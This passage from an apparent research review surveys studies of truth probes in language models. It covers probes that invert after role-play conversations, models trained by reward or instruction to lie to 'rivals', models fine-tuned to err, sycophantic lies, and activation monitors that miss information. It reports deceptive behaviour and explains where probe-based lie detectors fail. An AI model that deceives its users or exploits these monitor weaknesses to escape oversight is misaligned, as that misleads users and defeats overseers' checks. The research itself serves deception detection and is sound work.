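Similarly, the mixed-context probe's margin stayed positive on generic questions but became negative on the topic questions in both conversations. The probe trained without opposite-day examples gave similar results, so adding those examples to the training did little to prevent the reversal.

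A general signal to give the opposite answer can't explain this topic-specific reversal, because it would have reversed the science questions too. The effect did spread somewhat, since Gemma became much less accurate about what it is after a conversation in which it had apparently claimed to be a god.

The stability of the generic facts is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe did on generic questions in these same conversations. There may also be few topic questions. The consciousness percentages would fit only 22 questions, with 19 correct before the conversation and 8 after it.

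Contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues that needs no labels, was no more robust. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that reached at least 90% accuracy on generic questions with no conversation. This fixed which end of the axis counted as "true", so they could detect a later swap, which the original scoring would hide. After the conversations, accuracy on questions about the conversation's topic was often at or below chance, and some runs fell below chance even on generic questions.

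They also probed the other layers of Gemma. Probes could first read truth reliably about a third of the way through, at around layers 24 to 26, and the topic questions were already reversed there. The order of the conditions stayed the same through the later layers. Under lie instructions, by contrast, honest-only probes tend to work in early layers and reverse later. There is thus no sign in these conversations that the model first retrieves the right answer and then overrides it, at least at the answer token. It could have done so at an earlier token, while processing the question.

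The reversal was somewhat weaker in the smaller, 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Size itself could be the cause, or the smallest model may be worse at using a long conversation.

### A role or a belief

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing while its underlying knowledge stays the same. One reason is that it made little difference who had produced the conversation. When they sent Gemma the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies, changing the messages only where those replies required it, the topic readings reversed in much the same way as in the replay.

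Better evidence comes from an argument between two copies of a language model, in which one claimed that they were conscious and the other that they weren't. After a few turns, the probe's readings swung depending on which side the model was speaking for. These swings are consistent with a signal for what the current speaker would claim. If the model had been weighing the arguments as evidence, the readings should have changed more gradually, because both sides' earlier arguments remained in the context.

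The researchers also partly undid the effect of the chakra conversation. They added a final turn in which the user reveals that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its replies, and a scripted reply criticises the earlier claims. This moved the topic margin a long way back toward the right answers, though not above zero. Unexpectedly, the margin on generic questions got worse, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. A fall in the margin therefore doesn't always mean that the model is about to say something false.

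Explicit fiction had a much weaker effect. In these tests, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's reply contained one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the probe's readings, even though the user had asked for ten pages, so a long text on a topic isn't enough to reverse them. A story about a language model with the tested model's name that becomes conscious changed the readings somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did.

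This supports the role-play account, but the stories differed from the conversations in several ways. They were openly fictional, they came in a single turn, and the model didn't make the claims in its own voice. To test the effect of open fiction alone, researchers could replay the chakra conversation with an opening user message that asks the model to improvise a fictional guru. The model would make the same claims over the same number of turns, and only the explicit pretence would be new.

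The role-play account also leaves open what the probe is reading. The model might represent the truth about chakras along another direction while this probe picks up what someone in that role would claim, or there may be no separate truth signal for the topic while the role lasts. Refitting a probe on topic questions across both contexts would help distinguish these possibilities, but Lampinen and colleagues didn't do this.

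They acknowledge several other limits. Each conversation needs its own set of questions, so they tested only a few conversations. Because they read the activations after the answer, they couldn't easily test whether the direction they found affects the model's output. Their steering experiments used a different direction, which they read before the answer. Asking the question might itself change the role the model is playing.

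The ground truth for the consciousness questions is also debatable, because the scoring treats "No" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" and some readers will consider that an open question. If it is, the reversal shows a change of position rather than a change from true to false. The main finding doesn't depend on whether models are conscious, though, because the answers about chakras are less ambiguous and Gemma's accuracy fell even further on those.

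### Why prompted personas seem to change less

Lampinen and colleagues' results differ from those of Sturgeon and colleagues partly in degree, since persona prompts also brought the scores of true statements and the character's false beliefs closer together, though without reversing their order. Four differences in study design could explain the contrast.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues | Tested? |
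|---|---|---|---|
| Where the probe reads | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn | Last token of a statement in the user's turn | Partly |
| Subject of the claims | The topic of the conversation, including the model itself | Science and history of the character's era | Only indirectly |
| Preceding text | A conversation in which the model makes the claims | A character description, or up to 32 biographical exchanges | No |
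| Probe training | Chat questions, including opposite-day versions | Plain statements | Yes, but only with persona prompts |

The reading position affects how well a probe works. Von Klinski and colleagues took a probe trained on plain statements and applied it to answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave in character or as the assistant. Reading the token that marks the end of the model's turn, instead of the last token of the statement, raised the AUROC from 0.628 to 0.900. A probe that reads at a poor position could miss a reversal as easily as it misses the truth. However, Sturgeon and colleagues' results changed little when they moved their statements into the model's turn. Nobody has read the same persona statements at an answer token like the one Lampinen and colleagues used.

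The best evidence concerns the difference in probe training. Von Klinski and colleagues added forced wrong-answer questions to their own probe's training, which is close to opposite-day training, and tested that probe on the same Gemma 3 27B. When true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, adding these questions and a third topic raised the AUROC from 0.668 to 0.900. Training of this kind therefore doesn't cause reversals, and a probe trained this way can keep working when the model plays a flat-earther. The conversation or its subject seems a more likely cause.

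The results depend partly on the subject. On Gemma 3 27B, the improved probe's AUROC was 0.992 for the conspiracy theorist but only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The wizard's questions include whether a winged horse is a living animal. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn so much about famous fictional worlds that facts about those worlds become entangled with facts about the real one. A model's claims about its own nature might be similarly unstable, but no experiment has compared them with historical claims in the same conversation.

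Von Klinski and colleagues used single-turn prompts and left longer conversations for future work. Lu and colleagues studied longer conversations, but without truth probes. They used simulated users to talk to three models for up to 15 turns and tracked the models' positions on the Assistant Axis, which runs from the ordinary assistant to other characters. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it in emotional conversations and in philosophical ones about AI self-awareness, which is also the subject of Lampinen and colleagues' consciousness conversation.

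The drift depended more on the latest message than on how far the model had already moved. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position changed from the previous reply. This fits the rapid swings in the two-sided argument and suggests that the kind of message matters more than the length of the conversation. Researchers would have to record both the position on the axis and a truth probe's readings in the same conversations to link the two findings.

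Stating a falsehood in the prompt may not be enough to change how a model represents it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. They read its middle layers with a Jacobian lens and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model processed a reply. The Jacobian lens is a refinement of the logit lens that learns to translate a layer's activations into the final layer's format.

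These words appeared well above their normal level in the unmodified model, even though the reply came from a fine-tuned model that treated the falsehood as true. The unmodified model therefore still detected the falsehood in a replayed text, unlike the model in the chakra conversation. However, the unmodified model was smaller, and the lens measures signs of doubt instead of ranking true and false answers. The two methods might give different results for the same conversation, since truth probes tended to classify prompted falsehoods as true in *Believe It or Not*.

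Training can remove a model's apparent doubt about false facts in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, stating each document's fact in the prompt. When the fine-tuned model received a new false fact in the same format, words for falsehood appeared no more than they did for true facts. A prompt's effect on how a model represents a fact may therefore depend on how the model was trained to use such prompts.

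### Opinions and actions after long contexts

Large commercial models also change their answers as a conversation or document gets longer, though researchers outside the companies usually can't probe their activations. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after a long task. In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or whether to answer a potentially unsafe request. In another, a model read political texts of up to 80,000 words. The researchers also gave the models practical tasks in which their choice of action implied a position. The table shows how often the positions changed.

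| Model | Debate, stated position | Debate, action | Reading, stated position | Reading, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

Grok 4, which took part only in the reading and research tasks, changed its stated position 27.2% of the time after reading. When one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds, GPT-5 changed its stated position in up to 72.7% of cases. Most of the change in stated positions came in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A test that only asks a model for its position after a short exchange could therefore underestimate how much its actions will change later.

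Reading political texts had an effect even though nobody was arguing with the model, while stories had a weak effect in Gemma. The two results may be compatible, because political texts contain real arguments and the questions concerned opinions on issues such as gun control, where a model can change its position without representing anything false as true.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the changes came from the passages most relevant to each question. Masking up to 200 of the most closely related sentences had no consistent effect. With conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its position 90% of the time when all 200 were masked. Geng and colleagues attribute the changes to the overall framing of the text rather than particular pieces of information. The model could be inferring what kind of author or reader the text implies, but it could also be picking up arguments from sentences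 that weren't masked. The study measured only answers and actions, so it can't show whether the models' internal representations also changed.

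## Separating a model's judgment from the answer it must give

If a truth probe inverts because it partly reads the answer the model is about to give, removing that part should make the probe work again. Jang and colleagues tried this with questions that reverse the required answer without asking for anything false, and the probe recovered almost completely. Other experiments found that a model can store a fact from its prompt in one place and use separate directions to choose which fact to report.

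### The same input under different instructions

Jang and colleagues had each model answer a question and then judge its own answer. The main experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and four sets of questions, from school mathematics to trivia. The basic instruction was "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." In other versions, the model had to reply with a letter, a digit or a sentence, use "No" to mean correct and "Yes" to mean incorrect, or judge whether the answer was *incorrect*.

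A difference-in-means probe was computed from the final layer, at the last token before the verdict, using only the basic instruction. Changing the symbols hardly affected this probe. On letters and sentences, its AUROC was on average within 0.009 of a refitted probe's. But negating the question lowered its AUROC from 0.815 to 0.650.

To find out why, they compared activations for the same input $i$ under two instructions, $a$ and $b$:

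$$d_i = h_i^{(a)} - h_i^{(b)}.$$

Anything that depends only on the input cancels. They then subtracted the average difference, which removes any constant shift caused by the wording. What remains is the part of the instruction's effect that varies from input to input. Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which these remainders vary most. Jang and colleagues kept only as many directions as came out nearly the same in both halves of the data (the median was eight) and made them the columns of a matrix $E$. They call the space that these directions span the expression subspace. If $w$ is the original probe, the cleaned probe is

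$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^\top)\,w,$$

where $EE^\top w$ is the part of $w$ inside the subspace. They call what this probe reads the isolated judgment. Fitting $w$ takes labels for which answers are right, but finding $E$ doesn't.

In a made-up example where each activation has three numbers, the first could represent the model's judgment, the second its answer and the third the wording.

| Proposed answer | "Correct?" | "Incorrect?" | Difference | Minus the average |
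|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 3, 0) | (1, −3, 2) | (0, 6, −2) | (0, 6, 0) |
| Wrong | (−1, −3, 0) | (−1, 3, 2) | (0, −6, −2) | (0, −6, 0) |

The average difference is $(0, 0, -2)$, and the remainders lie along $e = (0, 1, 0)$. The probe fitted on the "Correct?" column is $w = (1, 3, 0)$, up to scale. As in the two-component model, it inverts, scoring the right answer 10 under "Correct?" and $-8$ under "Incorrect?". Since $w \cdot e = 3$, isolation gives $(1, 3, 0) - 3\,(0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0)$. The resulting probe scores right answers 1 and wrong ones $-1$ under both questions.

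### How much of the probe's accuracy returns

Jang and colleagues tested the method on instructions they had not used to find $E$. For correctness, they found the subspace using five answer formats and negated questions about entailment (whether one statement follows from another) and safety (whether a response is safe). For entailment and safety, the negated questions were about correctness instead. The table shows AUROCs.

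| New instruction | Original probe | Isolated judgment | Refitted probe | Model's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, negated question | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| Correctness, "No" stands for "correct" | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
| Correctness, "False" stands for "correct" | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| Correctness, 0 stands for "correct" | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |
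| Entailment, negated question | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.627 |
| Safety, negated question | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 | 0.782 |

Any two truth directions can be split into a shared part and a part that changes sign, so recovery on the instructions used to find $E$ would prove little. Recovery on new instructions and tasks is better evidence for an answer variable, because a subspace found partly from safety questions shouldn't help with trivia if each instruction turned the truth direction in its own way.

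Across the 14 combinations of model and dataset, the original probe's AUROC tended to drop more where the model applied the negation correctly (a rank correlation of 0.62), a difference the averages hide. Qwen2.5-14B answered negated trivia questions well (0.853), and its probe inverted, with an AUROC of 0.174. Qwen2.5-7B tended to answer negated exam questions as if the word were "correct" (0.351), and its probe fell only from 0.779 to 0.733. The original probe therefore seems to follow the answer the model gives, even when the prompt calls for a different one. There are exceptions, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which handled negated mathematics questions well although its probe still scored 0.944.

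One control removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, which left the probe unchanged. This is a weak test because eight random directions among thousands contain well under 1% of a typical probe's squared length, while the expression subspace contained about half. Erasing the information about which instruction the model had received is a more informative test, and it didn't help either (the median AUROC under negation went from 0.694 to 0.695). In the example above, this would be like removing the third number, which doesn't cause the inversion.

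A more serious worry is that negating the question sometimes changes the model's judgment. The paired differences would then contain part of the judgment, and those cases might be responsible for $E$'s effect. Jang and colleagues therefore re-estimated $E$ using only pairs where the model expressed the same judgment both times, such as "Yes" to "correct?" and "No" to "incorrect?". The median AUROC under negation was 0.784, versus 0.805 using all pairs, so changed judgments can't explain most of the recovery.

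They also fitted a probe to the model's own Yes/No verdicts instead of the right answers. When the model contradicted itself under the negated question, the isolated version of this probe still matched the original verdict, with an AUROC of 0.953. If the model's judgment had changed, the probe should have matched the new verdict. But the probe might partly read something else that predicts the original verdict and doesn't change under negation, such as how hard the question is.

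### The answer interferes late

The probe stops working only in the later layers. This table shows AUROCs for probes fitted at four depths.

| Depth | Basic question, original probe | Negated question, original probe | Negated question, isolated judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| 75% | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.818 |
| 90% | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.811 |
| Final layer | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

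A probe can thus read the model's judgment halfway through the model, before the answer disrupts the reading. When the answer format came before the question, a classifier could tell the instructions apart almost perfectly before the model began its reply, so the instruction doesn't simply arrive late.

Steering gave similar results. At 75% depth, adding the probe direction pushed the model toward the verdict "correct", even when the letter B stood for "correct". At 90% depth, the same intervention pushed the model slightly away from "correct" when B stood for it. The effects were modest. Steering from one standard deviation below normal to one above raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points under the basic question.

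Under lie instructions, the truth directions in Llama-3.1-8B begin to diverge at around layer 9 of 32, which seems earlier than the point where the probe fails. However, this divergence is measured as an angle, which can widen long before a probe fails, so the two results may describe the same process.

### Lies are still untested

Jang and colleagues did not use lie instructions, and no later work seems to have applied their method to such instructions. When a proposed answer is correct, a model that answers "No" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" is being honest. Lying might reverse the answer along the same directions as this kind of negation, or it might involve other directions, such as one representing the intent to deceive. One could test this by finding $E$ from honest negated questions, removing it from a probe trained only on honest prompts, and applying that probe to lying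 prompts. If removing $E$ restored the probe's accuracy, lying would seem to share an answer signal with negation.

Huan and colleagues come closest in method. They took the differences in activations between 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for a lie and one for the truth, and used the main direction of those differences for steering. But all 200 differences pointed the same way along this direction, so it includes the constant shift between prompts that Jang and colleagues subtract. In Huan and colleagues' example, the prompt asking for a lie also names the false answer, Berlin, while the one asking for the truth names no city.

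Some evidence suggests that relevant facts stay readable inside a model during deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested models that had been told to deceive but could work out from a record what someone was entitled to. In Qwen3.5-27B, a signal for the correct entitlement could still be decoded before the model replied. The paper doesn't treat this signal as a belief or as a cause of the lie.

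### Choosing between a character's belief and reality

A prompt can also require a false answer by asking what someone else believes. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". To do this, they had to keep both colours available and choose the one that fit the sentence.

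The researchers looked for small subspaces that control the answer in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their method is in effect activation patching restricted to a few directions. It trains these directions so that copying only the part of an activation that lies along them from another run changes the answer as intended.

One such subspace, which Steele and colleagues call a value slot, holds the colour itself at the token that carries it. When they trained this subspace to control answers about Anna's belief, it also controlled answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of the effect. The model therefore seems to use the same directions for a colour whether the colour is real or only believed.

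Another set of directions, which Steele and colleagues call a router, selects which colour to report at the end of the question. To check that a router doesn't carry a colour of its own, they copied it from a text about a different object in a different colour. Suppose that text is about a bowl that Ben believes is green. The model would normally complete "The cup is" with "red", since it defaults to reality. With the belief router copied in, it completes the sentence with "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, rather than "green". This worked in every test case, and a separate reality router worked in the other direction. Removing the matching router from OLMo-2 reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2.2% on reality questions, so the model normally relies on these directions.

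One control failed in Qwen, where copying a belief router into a question that was already about belief partly disrupted the answer when it should have changed nothing. The texts were also very simple, with four possible colours.

In this task, then, the model can give the false colour without changing what it represents about reality. Role-play could work in a similar way, with a router selecting between what Darwin believed and what is true, but Darwin's prompt doesn't list his mistakes, so the model has to infer them. Steele and colleagues tested a simple kind of inference, in which the text says only what Anna saw. A subspace trained on stated beliefs had 74% to 97% of its usual effect on inferred ones in the base models, and the reverse transfer was similar. That makes routing more plausible for roles, although inferring Anna's belief from what she saw is much easier than reconstructing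 Victorian physics.

### Decoding whole facts from the prompt

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) decodes facts instead of a single truth score. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist," the probes recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Linear probes at layer 20 of 40 in Tulu-2-13B first identify names, countries, foods and occupations. A lookup step then assigns each attribute to the name whose activation matches it best within a 50-dimensional "binding subspace". The researchers found this subspace by erasing the information about which attribute belonged to whom and working out which changes to the activations would restore it.

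Each text contained six facts about two people. The researchers then put "Always answer the opposite," which is close to a lie instruction, in front of the text.

| Text | All six facts right, model's answers | All six facts right, probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 97% |
| Simple sentences, with the instruction | 7% | 98% |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% |
| Short stories, with the instruction | 4% | 55% |

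The instruction made the model's answers much less accurate but did not affect the probes. The 7% figure overstates how bad the answers were. Feng and colleagues also report an overlap score, which is the number of facts in both the decoded and the true list divided by the number in either. The model scored 0.49, which corresponds to roughly four right facts out of six.

The probes read the model's activations at the names and attributes in the text, before the model had a question to answer, so there was no reason to expect an answer signal there. The experiment therefore shows that the instruction didn't corrupt the facts as the model processed them, but it can't show what happens at the last token of the prompt, where truth probes invert.

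The decoded facts weren't always faithful, either. After Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, the overlap score on those texts fell from 0.78 to 0.68 for the probes and from 0.78 to 0 for the model's answers. Gender stereotypes also affected the probes, though less than they affected the model's answers.

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) looked at ordinary mistakes. Models were given a list of eight items, each paired with a task, followed by random text and a question about one item. When a model answered wrongly, a probe on its activations found the right task 19.6 percentage points more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing, on average across 14 models. Steering toward the probe's answer raised accuracy by an average of 16.8 points in the eight models tested, so the models had information they weren't using well.

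A probe can be more accurate than the model's answer even when the model hasn't lost information on the way to its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give an example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. A model always scores answer A at 0, and scores answer B at $-1$ when B is right and $-2$ when A is right. It always picks A, yet B's score reveals the right answer every time. In a fully trained Pythia-1.4B, they found no clear advantage for a decoder that read the final activations over one that read only the answer scores. When a truth probe stays accurate under a lie instruction, researchers need to make the same comparison before concluding that the truth can't be decoded from the answer scores.

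What a monitor can detect also depends on which part of the activations it reads. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether "who did what to whom" can be read from the part that the Jacobian lens can translate into words. In three models, the roles were almost perfectly readable from the full residual stream, but no more readable from this part than from a random subspace of the same size. A monitor that reads only this part might identify the people and actions in a sentence but miss who did what.

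### One answer variable or several

These results are more consistent with a few reusable directions for yes-or-no answers than with a single variable for every kind of answer. The best evidence for reuse is that about three directions, found using only negated entailment and safety questions, repaired the correctness probe almost as well as the full expression subspace did. They worked for negated questions (0.801) and when "No" meant correct (0.777). A single direction was nearly enough in the first case but not in the second.

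The signal may also be narrower than "the answer the prompt calls for". Jang and colleagues' original probe failed when "No" or "False" meant correct, but its performance fell only a little when 0 meant correct and hardly at all when A and B were swapped. The probe seems to pick up whether an answer affirms or denies. Such a signal could explain why a probe inverts when a model lies by answering "True" or "False", but there is less reason to expect it when the lie is the name of a city.

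Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lies. The probes also did poorly when true statements contradicted what the user expected and false ones matched it. A single signal for the expected answer could explain both failures, but so could two separate signals.

Different kinds of unreal or past situations partly share routers. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, trained a subspace to choose the right colour in one kind, such as hypotheticals, and applied it to others, including beliefs, paintings and the past. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the trained subspace's effect on the kind it was trained on, transfer averaged 0.71 to 0.89 in three models with about 3 billion parameters. But the routers for "believes" and "used to believe"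 had no effect on each other, even though both used the same value slot.

Even for a single fact, a model can have separate signals for what it says and what it does next. In another of Steele and colleagues' experiments, a rule sent blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on one subspace always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who received the object. Intervening on a different subspace always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. Correcting what a model says about a fact may therefore leave its reasoning from that fact unchanged.

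## How a probe's training data can create or hide an inversion

Jang and colleagues repaired an inverted probe by removing the part that read the required answer. A probe trained on honest prompts can acquire this part because the true answer and the required answer are always the same on those prompts. Changing the training examples can therefore make an inversion appear or disappear without any change in the language model's activations.

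### A game with an ally and a rival

Jayabahu built a game in which this ambiguity is exact. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The model replies with a letter, and each prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1, so a letter doesn't always stand for the same bit.

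On ally trials, the secret bit and the required answer are the same. A probe trained to predict one gets exactly the same labels as a probe trained to predict the other, so the two are a single probe. Only rival trials can show which of the two it follows. Here are four made-up rival trials:

| Trial | Secret bit | Required answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
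| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

If the probe follows the truth, trials 1 and 2 should score above trials 3 and 4. This holds for one of the four possible pairs (0.6 against 0.4), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. If the probe follows the required answer, trials 3 and 4 should score higher, as they do in the other three pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Each pair counts toward one label or the other, and a tie counts half toward each, so

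$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{required}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} .$$

An honest-only probe that scores 0.006 for truth therefore scores 0.994 for the required answer. These are the same finding.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B on the game until it gave every tested rival a false answer. At the final layer, just before the answer, the honest-only probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs, while a mixed-context probe on the same activations scored 1.000 in all three. The mixed-context probe was perfect from layer 4 of 42 onward. The honest-only probe was still reliable at layer 16, but in one run its AUROC had dropped to 0.354 by layer 26 and 0.008 by layer 27.

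Other models gave similar results, with two exceptions at the bottom of the table.

| Model | Source of the lying | False answers to rivals | Honest-only probe | Mixed-context probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
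| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward, same bit to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward, same bit to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The two exceptions never learned the game properly and told every rival the same bit, which was false about half the time. The required answer was still the opposite of the truth on every rival trial, so a probe that followed the required answer should have inverted. A probe that reads both the truth and the answer the model is about to give would not invert, because a constant answer adds the same amount to the probe's score on every rival trial and leaves the ranking by truth intact. The results therefore fit a probe that partly follows the model's own answer better than one that follows the required answer. Jayabahu doesn't test this directly, and a model that never learned the rule may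 not compute the required answer at all.

How often a model lies poorly predicts the probe's AUROC. In one training run of Llama-3.1-8B on a simpler version of the game, the AUROC fell from 0.828 to 0.372 while the share of false answers to rivals rose only from 95.9% to 96.4%.

### What the mixed-context result leaves open

The mixed-context probes were trained on 700 trials and the honest-only probes on roughly 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare them using equal amounts of data. Results from von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the kind of data matters more than the amount. When only the wrong answer used the brackets that the prompt asked for, a Llama 3.3 70B probe trained on plain facts about cities and Spanish words scored 0.105. Adding facts about chemical elements, and questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, to the training data raised the score to 1.000. The probe with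 the largest training set, 129,776 responses, scored 0.032.

A more serious limit is that the mixed-context probe may be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Steering along that probe's direction hardly affected the reward-trained Gemma's answers. Jayabahu therefore also tested a bit that the model has to infer. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Other prompts use "more" instead of "fewer" or swap the quantities, so neither the numbers nor the wording alone determines the bit.

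In a version of Gemma-2-9B instructed to deceive rivals, a mixed-context probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. A stated bit was readable by layer 4, so the delay is evidence that the probe wasn't just reading a copied word. A probe that Jayabahu trained on two of the four prompt templates scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onward.

The inversion was much weaker in this version of the game. The honest-only probe's lowest score was 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in Qwen2.5-14B. Gemma lied to only 54.5% of rivals and told 73.3% of allies the right bit, so it neither lied consistently nor did the task very well. Three attempts failed to train a model, through rewards, to lie about an inferred bit. The near-total inversion therefore hasn't been shown for a fact the model has to infer.

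### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare several prompts often train a new honest-only probe for each, so differences in the results can come from the probes. In the two-component model with equally strong signals, true statements lie at $(1, 1)$ under an honest prompt and at $(1, -1)$ under a lying one. The probes $(1, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 1)$ both classify honest data perfectly and give a true statement a score of 1.2 under the honest prompt. Under the lying prompt, the first gives it 0.8 and the second gives it $-0.8$, so only the second inverts.

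Jayabahu found a real case of this in Llama-3.1-8B. The model played the simpler version of the game under 15 instructions for dealing with rivals. Jayabahu trained an honest-only probe under one instruction, froze it and applied it to the other 14, then compared it with probes refitted for each. On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

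The gap between the refitted and frozen probes was largest under a strongly worded instruction to lie on every rival request, where they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same trials. Both were 100% accurate on new ally trials, so no check on honest data could have revealed the difference. The model's behaviour didn't predict it either, since another instruction produced almost the same share of lies (80.3%, compared with 80.5%) but a refitted score of 0.998.

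The activations also varied with the instruction, and from layer 16 onward they differed more on rival trials than on ally trials. The spread in refitted scores therefore may not come entirely from the probes. A frozen probe shows only that the old direction still works.

Freezing a probe can also create an inversion. Jayabahu trained mixed-context probes on stated bits in the reward-trained Gemma and applied them to inferred bits, where their AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes refitted on the inferred bits reached 1.000 by layer 24. Someone who saw only the frozen result might conclude that the model had no usable truth signal or that the signal had reversed.

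### Models trained to make mistakes

Mallen and colleagues studied the same ambiguity in models whose errors are more varied than flipping a binary answer. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. For example, in the sentiment task, Bob calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

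They trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. To summarise the results, they measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour a probe recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}} .$$

The floor is how well a probe trained on Bob's answers predicts the truth in Bob's context, and the ceiling is how well a truth probe predicts it in Alice's. Both come from the final layer. The best method, logistic regression on the activations for both possible answers to a question, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%; its AUROC was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

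These results depend on the layer. Probes in the middle layers usually kept following the truth in Bob's context, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe reaches 95% of its best performance above chance on the training prompts. If the best AUROC is 0.90, the threshold is $0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.88$. This rule is practical for a monitor because it requires no examples of untruthful behaviour.

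The later layers also still encoded the truth. Probes trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of 0.862 on his hard questions at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. As in Jayabahu's study, probes trained on honest contexts detected the truth in middle layers but became unreliable in later ones, while probes trained on the other context with truthful labels still worked.

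The 89% figure comes only from cases where Alice and Bob disagree, so it leaves out the wrong sums that both reject. Those sums could help distinguish a rotated truth direction from an answer variable.

### Kinds of lying that break transfer

A probe may also fail because its training data covers too few kinds of lying. Ying and colleagues trained probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B on statements about definitions, everyday facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes transferred well among these subjects but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two special datasets.

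One dataset contained sycophantic lies. The researchers first asked the model a science question on its own, then asked it again after a user who claimed to be an expert had given an answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user, and as honest if the user's answer matched the original one. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe that read only agreement couldn't distinguish the lies from the honest replies.

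The other dataset asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Here a *true* statement counted as a lie because it went against what the user expected. With these labels, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for the expected answer near 1. A score of about 0.55 could mean that the probe read some of both, not simply that it failed to detect truth.

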